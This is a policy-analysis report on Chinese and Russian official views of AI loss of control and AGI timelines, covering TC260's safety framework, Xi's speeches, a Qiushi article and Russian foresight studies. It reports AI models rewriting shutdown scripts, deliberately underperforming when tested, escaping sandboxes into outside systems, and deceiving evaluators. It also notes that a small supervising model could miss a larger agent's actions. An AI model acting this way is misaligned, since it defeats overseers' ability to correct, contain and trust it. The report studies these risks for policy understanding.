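Chinese officials have written about losing control of AI since 2024. By late 2026, Xi Jinping had raised the subject in speeches and the Communist Party's main journal had published on it. But officials seldom write to share a forecast, and what readers can infer about their expectations depends on the kind of text.

### Which texts carry the most authority

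| Kind of text | Who has to follow it | What it is good evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Speech by the top leader | The whole Party and government | Priorities, in general terms |
| Plan or policy from the Central Committee or State Council | Ministries and local governments | Where money and effort will go |
| Law or binding regulation | Companies, which face penalties | Dangers the state will accept costs to prevent |
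| Guidelines from one or more ministries | Officials in that field, and companies that want their approval | What regulators are likely to ask for next |
| Article in the Party's main journal | Nobody directly, but Party members study it | Arguments the Party accepts |
| Technical framework | Nobody, though regulators may judge companies by it | What specialists close to the government worry about |
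| Essay by a minister | The minister's own staff | That ministry's concerns |
| Newspaper commentary | Nobody | The message for the public and for foreigners |

The order is approximate, particularly in the lower half. Rank also varies within a single publication. In the Party journal Qiushi (求是, "seeking truth"), for example, Xi's texts carry far more authority than an article by a writer with no stated post.

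A speech by Xi has to suit every ministry and several foreign audiences, so its wording is general. Technical committees have less authority but can describe a danger in detail, because few people will treat the description as a promise.

Lower-ranking texts often contain whole sentences copied from higher-ranking ones without quotation marks. A copied sentence mostly shows that the writer is following the official line. Whatever the writer adds is better evidence of what specialists or officials at that level think.

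### Xi Jinping on human control

Xi gave the main speech at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Xinhua's commentary *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026) introduces it with four questions, the first being how people should get along with machines that "begin to think". Xi made four points. Only the second was mainly about danger, and in it he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response. The others were about open development, respect for different cultures and global governance, including a new World AI Cooperation Organization.

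Xi also said that AI should "always remain under human control", according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Straits Times. In 2025 he had called for similar monitoring and response systems to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. The newer phrase is a little more pointed, since "controllable" could simply mean that people can stop a system when they need to. But neither phrase shows how likely Xi thinks a loss of control is, or when he thinks it might happen.

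Other leaders have also been vague. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that one of China's top seven officials warned at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 of unrestrained AI competition. The warning was about how countries behave, so someone who expected AI to remain an ordinary tool could also have given it.

### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

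The AI Safety Governance Framework, issued every September since 2024, is the most detailed official account of AI's risks. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), a standards body, prepares and publishes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls TC260 the country's most influential AI standards body and treats the framework's second version as a statement of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks. Research organisations and leading companies helped to draft that version, according to *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025).

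The Framework also has a diplomatic purpose, so some of its language is meant for foreign governments. In the English edition of the first version, SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), TC260 presents the Framework as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

Companies do not have to follow the AI Safety Governance Framework. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that it is not mandatory but that regulators can measure companies against it, in CCTV's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the first version as "enacted" in its entry *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), which could wrongly suggest that it is binding. The Framework's political rank is also modest. People's Daily announced the third version on page 6, in Jin's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*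 (2026).

The wording on loss of control has changed with each version.

| Version | What TC260 wrote about losing control | How it presented the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control | A future possibility that nobody can rule out |
| 2.0, September 2025 | AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then obtain resources, copy itself and seek power | A future possibility, with a suggested trigger |
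| 3.0, September 2026 | AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, and models may evade safeguards and deceive testers | Partly a present problem |

#### The leap in the second version

The Straits Times describes the wording of the first two versions. The 2024 text included self-awareness as one of the steps and gave no reason why an AI would start to acquire resources. The "leap" added in 2025 helps to explain how people might be caught off guard, because tests done before a jump in a system's abilities are a poor guide to what it can do afterwards.

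TC260 also added a principle in 2025, 可信应用、防范失控 ("trusted application, preventing loss of control"). Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance, China Daily reported. He wrote in an interpretation published on the regulator's website that the Framework aimed to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

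#### Self-acceleration in the third version

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) opens with a sentence from Xi's July speech. Later, the preface describes a "self-accelerating trend" in which models learn and optimise on their own and improve themselves recursively. Xinhua's commentary on the speech has no similar sentence. TC260 adds that people should watch whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what they can foresee and control.

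TC260 asserts the first half of that sentence and leaves the second half as an open question. English accounts can blur this distinction. In the summary of Thorbecke's October column, the Framework warns that AI "may show" such a trend, but the Chinese is 已显现出, "has already shown". TC260 therefore treats self-improvement as having begun, as Tang Jie did when he described Zhipu's "smallest loop", but it does not predict an intelligence explosion.

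The principle on preventing loss of control keeps its heading, but its text now begins with a current problem, AI agents whose behaviour gets out of control (智能体行为失控). It then gives Xi's list of laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency response almost word for word. On its own, this principle is more about misbehaving software than human survival.

Clause 1.1 calls for timely action against risks to "human survival and development", and the introduction to the principles calls for research into shared rules for catastrophic AI risks. The same introduction makes AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), so TC260 evidently does not consider the possibility of catastrophe a reason to stop developing AI.

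The clearest change from 2024 is in clause 2.1.1(d), on behaviour that departs from expectations. TC260 writes that a model pursuing a task may obtain system privileges and outside resources without permission, bypass safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. The first version included obtaining outside resources in a future scenario, while the third lists it among the weaknesses of models, next to made-up answers and malicious prompts. The clause does not mention self-awareness, self-copying or the pursuit of power.

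A box beside the clause gives three examples:

- Some models disabled or rewrote a shutdown script so that they could continue a task.
- Some recognised that they were being tested, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.
- Some broke out of an isolated environment to improve their test scores and entered real outside systems.

The last example closely matches the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, although TC260 names no company in the box. TC260 attributes the examples to industry reports, so they do not show what Chinese government tests have found. In clause 2.2.3(c), it then explains how an agent with a legitimate goal could launch a cyberattack on its own, simply because the attack would help it achieve that goal.

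Other clauses have more to do with rivalry between states. TC260 lists export controls by "individual countries" as an AI safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. But it also criticises open models, which Chinese companies release in large numbers, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot repair every copy. This suggests that TC260 did not write the document only to promote Chinese industry.

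#### How officials presented it

Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement, does not mention self-acceleration. Nor does CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), in which officials and specialists explained the framework to the public. Wang Zhiwei, from a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, named contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak testing of safeguards as gaps to fill. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system of company self-assessment, outside verification and spot checks by regulators.

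The sentence on self-acceleration is therefore good evidence of the views of specialists the regulator trusts, but weaker evidence of the leadership's views, because the leadership did not draw attention to it.

### Emergency plans and rules for agents

Carrying out official plans and rules takes money and staff, so they are a useful check on these warnings. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The plan ranks well above the Framework, and it suggests the government thinks AI could cause a serious emergency. But it is unclear from the list entry whether officials had in mind a runaway system, a failed power grid or a panic over a fake video.

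The follow-up was mostly about ordinary incidents. In September 2025 TC260 published guidelines for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the guidelines did not explicitly address risks from the most advanced models. It also describes a revision of existing law that signalled the importance of AI but created no new binding duties for developers. According to Concordia AI, the government's arms control white paper raised the combination of AI with dual-use chemicals but did not cover AI-assisted biological, nuclear or cyber misuse.

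State testing has since come to cover more of the dangers in the Framework. CAICT, the think tank that had ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority in November 2025, released a new safety benchmark on 10 February 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the benchmark covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. CAICT may still think these dangers are distant, since it is sensible to test for an unlikely disaster if the test takes few resources.

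In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other bodies issued guidelines for AI agents. Their title, as translated in Cowhig (2026), *Preventing AI Doomsday? PRC AI Policy*, describes them as "implementation opinions" and refers to both "standardised application" and "innovative development". The Straits Times reports that, under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting improper behaviour by an agent, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it, and users should have the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

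The guidelines list 运行失控 ("operational loss of control") alongside poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and security flaws. As in Zeng's 2021 survey, 失控 could mean either a malfunction or an AI that nobody can stop. The measures would partly address both, but giving users the final say offers little protection if the agent hides what it is doing, which TC260 says models already sometimes do.

China may make some of this legally binding. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that the country was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. As of December 2026, the strongest official statements on loss of control are still in documents that do not legally bind companies.

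### September 2026: fearmongering and foreign models

Three Anthropic researchers warned in early September that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Global Times, a nationalist newspaper owned by People's Daily, reported the warning neutrally on 10 September. Its article, translated in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig 2026), told Chinese readers that AI was advancing faster than expected and might be accelerating towards a stage where nobody could control it.

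Official reactions were hostile after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, called for a slowdown. Global Times attacked the proposal as a "Cold War" tactic, and the foreign ministry complained of fearmongering. The newspaper had reported the danger itself, so it probably objected mainly to the slowdown and to who was proposing it. The American and Chinese governments were also due to discuss AI later that month, which gave Beijing a reason to publicly reject an American company's terms.

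Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on 13 September in the Cyberspace Administration's magazine. Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, called it a rare official article of its kind. A long extract in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长* (2026) gives Chen's six risks in this order:

1. **Political security.** Hostile forces can use fake videos, AI-written text and automated accounts to spread rumours and wage "cognitive warfare" against China.
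2. **Cyberattacks.** Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber mark a new stage in which AI finds software flaws on an industrial scale and attacks without human help.
3. **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign agencies collect data with AI, and careless Chinese users feed sensitive information into foreign products.
4. **Monopoly.** Some countries restrict access to technology in the name of national security.
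5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and unclear responsibility disrupt public order, and the law lags behind.
6. **War.** The side with better algorithms can gain the initiative on the battlefield.

None of these headings is about an AI that pursues its own goals. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that the essay does not mention human extinction. Halter (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, concludes that the Party worries mainly about how AI could affect its political control.

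Chen's order of priorities supports that reading, but his job may explain the list just as well, since the Ministry of State Security deals with spies, subversion and hostile foreign powers. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) adds that Chen linked AI governance to the new five-year plan's reforms of the national security system, so he was also explaining how AI fitted into his ministry's programme. His leaving out extinction is weak evidence that he thinks it impossible, and weaker evidence of what the rest of the government thinks.

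The next day, TC260 released the third version of the Framework, which warned about self-acceleration and threats to human survival. The Cyberspace Administration had guided that document and published Chen's essay in its magazine. Concordia AI had reported on 10 September that China's AI regulator was flagging loss-of-control risks. The foreign ministry and Chen seemed to dismiss the danger that week while TC260 warned of it, so following only one side would have given an incomplete picture of Beijing's position.

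### November 2026: the Qiushi article

On 16 November Qiushi published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. The byline is 青原 (Qing Yuan), with no post or institution. The article's three parts cover the challenges, the failings of existing institutions and what to do.

The first part includes a paragraph about risks that cross borders. Qing Yuan starts with forged recordings of politicians, then moves to AI-assisted attacks on water and electricity systems, and then to autonomous weapons that leave commanders less time to decide. Qing Yuan finds it "more alarming still" that the most advanced models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and warns that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and major risks that threaten human survival might even appear. Qing Yuan concludes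 that no country can manage such risks alone.

The phrase translated here as "intelligence explosion" is 智能爆发, which is looser than the technical term 智能爆炸 and could also mean a rapid surge in AI. The wording about goals and human survival is clear under either reading.

Outside specialists do not seem to have published any analysis of this passage yet, but it supports at least two readings. One is that the Party now accepts existential risk from AI as real. Editors of its main journal do not print a sentence about threats to human survival by accident, and Qing Yuan treats the first signs as already visible. The passage also describes the mechanism that Zeng Yi and many English-language researchers fear, in which an AI's goals diverge from human intentions.

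On the other reading, the passage mainly supports a diplomatic argument that risks which cross borders require global rules. The article then promotes the United Nations and China's own initiatives as the places to make them. It criticises "individual countries" for export controls and for small groups that exclude the developing world. It also gives far more space to the gap between rich and poor countries than to loss of control, and quotes World Bank figures that a few developed countries have 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital.

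Qing Yuan's proposals fit the diplomatic reading better. They start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. Someone who expected a threat to human survival within a few years would presumably want to start with the most dangerous models. But Qing Yuan justifies the slower route by saying that mistrust between the major powers already blocks work on military AI and joint risk assessment, so an official could believe in the danger and still think nothing more ambitious was possible.

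Both readings are probably partly right, since officials can believe in a danger and also use it to support a policy they already wanted. The diplomatic motive explains why the article appeared and what it recommends, but it does not fully explain the sentence on survival, because the forged recordings and attacks on power grids would have been enough to argue for global rules.

The contrast with September is also fairly small. The foreign ministry and Global Times were responding to an American company's plan to slow down, whereas Qing Yuan was arguing for a Chinese plan that included no slowdown. The article borrows Xi's sentence about keeping AI under human control and asks for both firm red lines and room for industry to experiment. Much of what it adds about danger had already appeared in the Framework or in expert commentary on it. The main change by November was that the idea had moved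 from a technical committee to the Party's own journal. The evidence that the leadership's thinking had really changed would be much stronger if Xi used similar words in a speech or regulators set binding limits on self-improving systems.

### Do officials expect general AI, and when?

The many dates in China's official plans are targets for industry. A 2017 State Council plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 sets adoption targets for new smart devices, AI agents and similar products of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The goal for 2035 is for China to have entered a new stage as an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society".

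None of these is a date for AGI. The Framework's preface, Xinhua's commentary and the Qiushi article don't give one, and the five-year plan for 2026–2030 does not appear to either. An adoption target can't be read as an AGI forecast, because people could use AI agents everywhere in 2030 without any agent matching a human expert across most intellectual work.

CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) describes the aim of AI Plus as spreading AI throughout society. It presents a "flywheel" in which innovation produces new uses, and those uses fund and guide further innovation. CAICT says safety should be at the core of this flywheel so that industry can keep growing. A government might plan for electricity or the internet in the same way. The plan is hard to reconcile with a firm expectation that machines will soon do most intellectual work by themselves, since that would undermine its assumptions about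 jobs and companies.

But the emphasis on industrial use may have other causes. Chinese companies have had less access to the best chips, so the government may prefer to compete where computing power matters less. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese AI to both constraints on industry and Beijing's policy focus. Adoption also makes sense for a government that is unsure about AGI, because factories and hospitals benefit from better software whether or not AGI is developed. And a government that expected AGI soon might not want its rivals to know.

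The AI Plus policy therefore suggests only that in August 2025 China's planners were not organising the economy around the early arrival of AGI. It is weak evidence of what they think now, after a year in which Zhipu put billions of yuan into self-improvement and OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. The closest thing to an official forecast is TC260's statement that AI has started to accelerate its own development, but it gives no date for AGI.

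## Russian foresight exercises and researchers' forecasts

Since 2024, Russian institutions have run two large foresight exercises on AI. The Higher School of Economics (HSE University) in Moscow led the first, and an international alliance with close ties to Sber led the second. Sber, also called Sberbank, is a state-controlled bank that develops the GigaChat language models. Both exercises treated general AI as a field of research, and neither gave a year for its arrival. Individual researchers and managers speak more freely, but they mostly discuss the path to general AI or its dangers, and seldom its timing.

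### The Higher School of Economics foresight

HSE University reported that it carried out its study with Sber between February and May 2024. The government wanted the results for a new national research programme on AI. Participants in a session under Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko also decided to recommend that the Russian Academy of Sciences use them from 2025 when choosing projects. The experts were therefore helping to decide which basic research the state should pay for.

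Sokolov, Yatskin and Maibakh (2025), in *Identification of National Research Priorities in AI*, describe five stages:

1. Software searched international research papers for trends and fast-growing topics.
2. The team interviewed business leaders, officials and scientists who had published at the top AI conferences.
3. It surveyed leading Russian researchers, chosen by citation record.
4. Experts met in workshops to discuss research problems.
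5. A final survey checked which problems were the most promising.

A council of more than 50 experts from science, business and government supported the work. Survey respondents needed an h-index of at least 7, meaning at least seven papers with seven or more citations each. Many researchers reach that early in their careers, so "leading" overstates how selective the survey was. Sokolov and colleagues do not give the number of respondents.

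The team divided AI into 11 areas and kept nine, for which the experts listed 113 research problems. The total elsewhere in the same slides is 127, the figure HSE University had announced in 2024, so the count depends on the version of the list.

The experts judged each field by its chance of a world-class breakthrough, its usefulness for major social and economic problems, and the availability of skilled people and equipment. Sokolov and colleagues then compared the fields by innovation potential and commercial promise. Explainable AI, language models that also handle images or sound, and methods of integrating people with machines did well on both. Alignment, the work of making an AI's goals match what people want, had high research value but less immediate commercial use.

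A ranking like this is not a probability forecast, because an expert who expects AGI sooner may rank AGI research lower. Suppose an expert is certain that an American company will build AGI by 2030 using a million chips. That expert could sensibly give AGI research a low rank because Russia is short of computing power. A colleague who thinks AGI is fifty years away could rank it highly because the basic research is cheap and Russia has good mathematicians.

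One of the nine areas in the results is "Elements of AGI", which covers reasoning, lifelong learning, hybrid AI, embodied AI, and models of the brain and mind. The safety area covers alignment, explainability, secure development and protection against the use of AI for hacking. Neither area has a heading for loss of control or human extinction, perhaps partly because the team had excluded social, humanitarian and economic questions from the project. The slides contain one forecast with a date, that industry will use generative AI twice as intensively by 2030.

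The exercise also depends more on English-language opinion than it appears to. For a component called "Genius Forecasts", the team gave a language model transcripts of speeches by Elon Musk, Andrew Ng, Andrej Karpathy and other prominent figures, and asked it to identify the speakers' views on where research should go. HSE University (2025) left the words "AGI" and "Alignment" in English in a Russian version of the slides. If Russian priorities resemble American ones, it may be because the experts started from American material.

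### The AI Alliance session on when AGI might emerge

The International AI Alliance, a group of industry associations from many countries, ran the second exercise, AI Horizons, through 2025. The alliance's secretary general is a Sber manager.

At one session, held in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, on 8 August 2025, more than 20 experts discussed the future of AI, including when AGI might emerge. The speakers came from Russia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. Alexander Kraynov, who directs AI development at the Russian search company Yandex, was one of two moderators.

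*The eighth round of the international scientific foresight session on artificial intelligence* (2025), published by the organiser, Альянс в сфере искусственного интеллекта, gives no dates for AGI and does not define it. It reports only that participants saw a need to balance innovation with security, wanted international cooperation and had hopes for energy-efficient technology. Almost any group of AI experts would agree with these points, whenever they expected AGI, so although the session is evidence that Russian experts discuss AGI timelines, it does not show what their timelines are.

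Other sessions focused more on research planning. Skoltech (2025), a technical university near Moscow, said its session set priorities for research and deployment in 2025–2026. Participants at the Serbian session called AI's energy consumption a critical issue for AGI, according to Альянс в сфере искусственного интеллекта.

### What the AI Horizons report expects

The Alliance published its conclusions in November 2025 as *Горизонты искусственного интеллекта* (2025), or "Horizons of Artificial Intelligence". More than 270 researchers from 36 countries took part, in 21 sessions and 32 in-depth interviews. The organisers looked for an h-index of at least 15 and a recent record at top conferences or in leading journals, a much stricter standard than HSE's. About half the sessions took place outside Russia, in countries including Morocco and Cuba, so the results do not represent Russian opinion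 alone. Sber had a large part in the writing, as eight of the nine people on the production team work there.

The method also hides disagreement. Participants gave independent opinions in interviews, group sessions turned these into a consensus, and editors wrote up the consensus for each area. If half of a group expects AGI by 2030 and the other half by 2070, they will not agree on a date, but they may agree that the term is hard to define and that progress will be gradual. The chapter on AGI reads much like this, calling the definition "fluid" and predicting that progress will come from several lines of research converging rather than from a single leap. Ivan Oseledets, who heads the Russian AI institute AIRI, is one of three scientists thanked for work on the chapter.

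The chapter forecasts the fastest progress over the next three to five years, until about 2028–2030, in AI agents and continual learning. Systems that combine neural networks with explicit logic, and models of the brain, come later. The chapter argues that scaling has exposed the limits of current models, which produce false information, are poor at detecting their own errors and are expensive to run. Its position is close to that of the Chinese scientists who wanted to supplement language models while continuing to use them.

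The chapter on algorithms lists AI systems that improve themselves without constant human supervision among the main drivers of progress, and suggests that AI's contribution to science could set off a "chain reaction" of faster discovery. These are the first steps of the argument for an intelligence explosion, although the chapter presents them as an opportunity. The report does not reconcile them with the gradual progress described in the AGI chapter.

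An appendix dates research tasks on a scale from 2025 to "2035+". Each task has an expected breakthrough year, when a major advance should bring a solution much closer, and an exhaustion year, when researchers should have little left to discover. AGI is not one of the tasks, and the closest ones are narrower, such as general models of reasoning or a system's model of the world and of itself. A breakthrough year of 2028 for reasoning, for example, would not mean AGI in 2028, because the list treats continual learning and embodiment as separate problems.

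### Alignment and loss of control in the report

The report's safety chapter lists five challenges: the lack of a rigorous theory of machine learning, alignment, explainability, secure development and misuse. Alignment here mostly means keeping a model's behaviour in line with social values and the law. The first research task on alignment concerns inaccurate data, information that is illegal to spread, and data that conflicts with society's values. A model could do well on all of this and still pursue a goal its developers never intended. Chinese rules on AI safety are similarly broad.

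In the chapter on society, under a heading about AI's effects on human thinking, the experts warn that autonomous agents increase several risks, including people losing control over what the systems do and decisions becoming harder to understand. They call for research into the long-term consequences and for rules on safe use. The AGI area also includes a task on recognising and managing deceptive behaviour. The experts gave no probabilities for these dangers and did not treat them as urgent.

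A figure in the safety chapter puts 27% of the area's topics under alignment, which is eight of the 30 topics listed in the appendix. This percentage shows how the editors divided up their list and does not measure money, effort or concern.

### Sber and Yandex

Alexander Vedyakhin, Sber's second-in-command, has given one of the few dated forecasts by a Russian company leader. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he told 凤凰网 that within 5–10 years (2031–2036) AI would change from a tool that answers questions into a "digital performer" that plans and completes long tasks by itself. According to В городе N's *В ближайшие 5–10 лет ИИ станет цифровым исполнителем сложных задач* (2026), he also expected an economy full of such agents to be the norm by then. He considered reliability a bigger obstacle than model size.

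Vedyakhin's forecast is about adoption. He said the change had already begun, and Sber's agents negotiate with suppliers and complete some purchases without staff. He estimated that 20–30% of Russian companies are introducing AI, but only a handful use agents that bring a measurable benefit. Still, someone who expected AI to beat top experts at nearly everything by 2028 would probably not describe the mid-2030s this way. His remarks are weak evidence that he has a longer timeline than the AI Futures Project, though he may have been talking about what interests a bank's customers.

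Sber and Yandex are more pessimistic about Russia's own position. BFM's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026) reports that German Gref, the head of Sber, told a cybersecurity conference in September 2026 that developing Russian AI was very difficult in current conditions, and that Kraynov agreed. Participants expected the gap with the United States and China to widen further because Russia lacks computing power, according to BFM's *Директор по развитию ИИ в «Яндексе»* (2026). The admission is credible because companies seldom advertise that they are behind, though admitting this also helps them ask for more computing power.

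Anton Frolov, who heads Sber's generative AI division, dismisses the fear that AI is escaping human control as the work of American public relations departments (Вести, *В Сбербанке уверены, что в США преувеличивают степень выхода ИИ за рамки задач*, 2026). He says companies like to boast that a model was clever enough to deceive its creators, and that they exaggerate the danger to distract investors from their lack of profits.

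He then said that GigaChat does the same things, breaking out of the container meant to isolate it, downloading the wrong material from the internet and flooding websites with requests. Frolov regards these as manageable defects, like any other software bug. His remedy is a "harness" (упряжка), a layer of software around the model that can include a second, usually smaller model that checks each action and blocks the bad ones.

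Frolov's admission undermines his argument. GigaChat's developer has no American investors to impress, so if GigaChat behaves this way too, American publicists did not invent the problem. He may still be right that the danger is manageable today. But a capable agent, unlike an ordinary bug, may try to get around a fix, and a small supervising model could miss what a larger one is doing. Isolation can also fail, as it did in July when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face.

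### Academics and independent specialists

Yuri Vizilter, scientific director of the AI institute at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, told a conference in the summer of 2026 that AI was developing faster than people could grasp. He argued that most people judge progress by new versions of chatbots, while the industry is already moving to agents that do professional work. If the pace continues, he expects a choice between abundance, with machines doing most of the work, and digital authoritarianism, with total control over the individual. CNews reported the talk in *Всеобщее благоденствие, робокоммунизм или цифровой фашизм?* ("Universal prosperity, robot communism or digital fascism?", 2026).

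Vizilter's dark scenario is about what people in power could do with AI, a different fear from Zeng Yi's. Vizilter was one of the chief editors of the AI Horizons report, and his talk is much more dramatic than the report. Other contributors may also hold stronger views than the report's consensus suggests.

Smolin, of the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow, and Shen write in *How and why to overcome the barriers between us and AGI* that AGI has been a practical goal since about 2017. They also believe that most scientists still think machines can never replace people, because people have souls, feelings and empathy and can be trusted. If they are right about their colleagues, many Russian scientists doubt AGI for reasons that better test scores would not change, such as a machine's lack of a soul.

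Anton Kolonin, founder of the software project Aigents, makes a more technical case against language models in an essay for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank. The essay responds to Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), which predicted superintelligence within a few years. Kolonin defines AGI as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex, changing environments with limited resources. Mathematically, this means solving optimisation problems in which any of a large number of inputs and outputs may change, while using as little time and energy as possible.

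He argues that language models fall short in several ways:

- **They do not learn from use.** A conversation stays in a temporary memory and never becomes part of the model. Training ChatGPT took over a month on a large cluster and, by his estimate, would take more than 300 years on a single chip.
- **They invent facts.** Developers reduce the problem with knowledge graphs, which are structured maps of concepts and the relations between them, but people still build these largely by hand.
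- **Nobody can inspect what they know.** Kolonin considers this essential before anyone trusts AI with health or safety.

His alternative combines a neural network, which gives quick intuitive answers, with a logical system that reasons with explicit concepts. Experts could extract what the network has learned, check it, and load verified knowledge back in without expensive retraining. He also cites a project by Sber and Novosibirsk State University that builds decision-making systems from probabilistic logic and a Soviet-era theory of how living things adapt.

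Kolonin's first objection is partly overstated. He writes that adding a large new body of knowledge means retraining the model from scratch, but developers can adapt an existing model by training a small number of extra parameters. The AI Horizons report lists one common method, LoRA. His broader point about continual learning is still valid. Under his definition of AGI, a system that outperformed every professional but needed an enormous data centre might not qualify, though it could meet most American definitions.

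Kolonin also has a practical reason to prefer his route. He wants AGI to run on a company's own server in its own country, because a foreign provider could cut off access for political reasons. Efficient logical methods would suit a country short of chips, whether or not they are the fastest way to AGI.

The IT specialist Ilya Korneichuk goes furthest, saying in November 2026 that artificial intelligence does not exist and shows no sign of appearing soon, according to ПРАЙМ's *Искусственного интеллекта не существует, заявил IT-эксперт* (2026). He presumably reserves the word "intelligence" for something like a human mind, so his remark is little help in predicting when machines will be able to do most human work.

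In a December 2025 poll by the state-owned pollster VCIOM, most Russian internet users said they expected more benefit than harm from AI, TASS reported.

### Emigration and who gets invited

Many AI researchers have left Russia since 2022, and the foresight exercises mostly missed them. HSE set out to consult leading researchers in Russia. The Alliance invited people from dozens of countries, but its map of participants does not include the United States or Britain, where the best-known Western AI laboratories are. There was at least one exception. Igor Lavrov, a specialist in spinal cord stimulation, works at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota but appears under Russia in the list of authors.

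It is hard to say which way this skews the results. Emigrants who joined leading foreign laboratories have worked near the strongest systems and may expect AGI sooner than former colleagues who have less computing power. But people also left because of the war, politics or the risk of conscription, which have little to do with their views on AI. The international conference surveys could reach both groups, but their published results don't include separate figures for Russians.

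Those who stayed often depend on the state or on Sber for money, computing power or a job. They can discuss digital authoritarianism in general terms, as Vizilter did, but criticising the Russian government's use of AI would be riskier. The citation thresholds also exclude independent writers without an academic career. The AI Horizons report does not list Alexey Turchin, who has written about existential risk for many years, as an author. Russia's largest exercise on the future of AI may therefore have had no input from the people in the country who have thought longest about human extinction.

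## Russian official documents and leaders' statements

The Russian government has officially defined strong AI but has not set a date for reaching it. Vladimir Putin speaks about AI every year, mostly about Russia's need for its own technology. He has said less about the danger from AI itself, though his remarks became more specific in autumn 2026.

### The national strategy

Putin approved the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence to 2030 on 10 October 2019. His decree, published in English as *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (President of the Russian Federation, 2019), requires an annual progress report to the president and funding in each federal budget from 2020 to 2030. The strategy is therefore a plan for ministries to carry out, like China's AI Plus policy.

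Russia's 2019 AI strategy makes general AI a goal of basic research. It uses the term универсальный (сильный) искусственный интеллект, "universal (strong) artificial intelligence", for AI that can solve varied tasks, think, interact and adapt to changing conditions as a person does. The strategy names three lines of research: imitating how living things make decisions, letting algorithms teach themselves new tasks, and having them break complex problems into parts. It also warns that success could have negative as well as positive consequences because of the social and technological changes that come with AI, but it does not describe those consequences.

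Putin revised the strategy on 15 February 2024. The new version added definitions of "large generative models" and "strong artificial intelligence", according to DataGuidance's *Russia*. Strong AI now means AI that can perform various tasks, interact with people and adapt to changing conditions without human involvement. Unlike the 2019 wording, this definition does not mention thinking or compare the machine with a person. It also sets no performance standard, so an AI agent that does many kinds of office work at a mediocre level might qualify. A Russian official who says that strong AI is close may therefore be predicting much less than an American who says the same about AGI.

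The revision also set numerical targets for 2030, none of which concerns strong AI. Russia aims to train 15,500 AI specialists a year, up from about 3,000 in 2022, and raise public trust in AI from 55% to 80%. It also aims to increase the combined power of its supercomputers from 0.073 exaflops to at least one exaflop, or a billion billion calculations per second. Roughly 1,000 to 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do that, depending on how precise the calculations are. Tang Jie of Zhipu says foreign companies are planning clusters of one or two million chips. Russia's target would be far too low for a government that expected raw computing power to produce general AI by 2030 and wanted to build it first.

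Both versions of the strategy list safety among their principles. They rule out using AI to harm people deliberately and call for reducing the risk of other bad consequences. The 2024 revision discusses obstacles to Russian AI development in more depth, including shortages of computing power and specialists and restrictions imposed by "unfriendly" states. Neither version appears to discuss an AI that escapes human control.

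Russia is preparing to revise its national AI strategy again. In April 2026 Putin announced a committee to draw up and coordinate the country's AI strategy, according to GMT8 Press' *Putin announced the establishment of a committee* (2026). On 26 November he proposed updating the strategy and extending it to 2036, Izvestia reported. The current version predates AI agents that work for days at a time, so the next version will be better evidence of what Russian officials now expect.

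### Putin on leadership and independence

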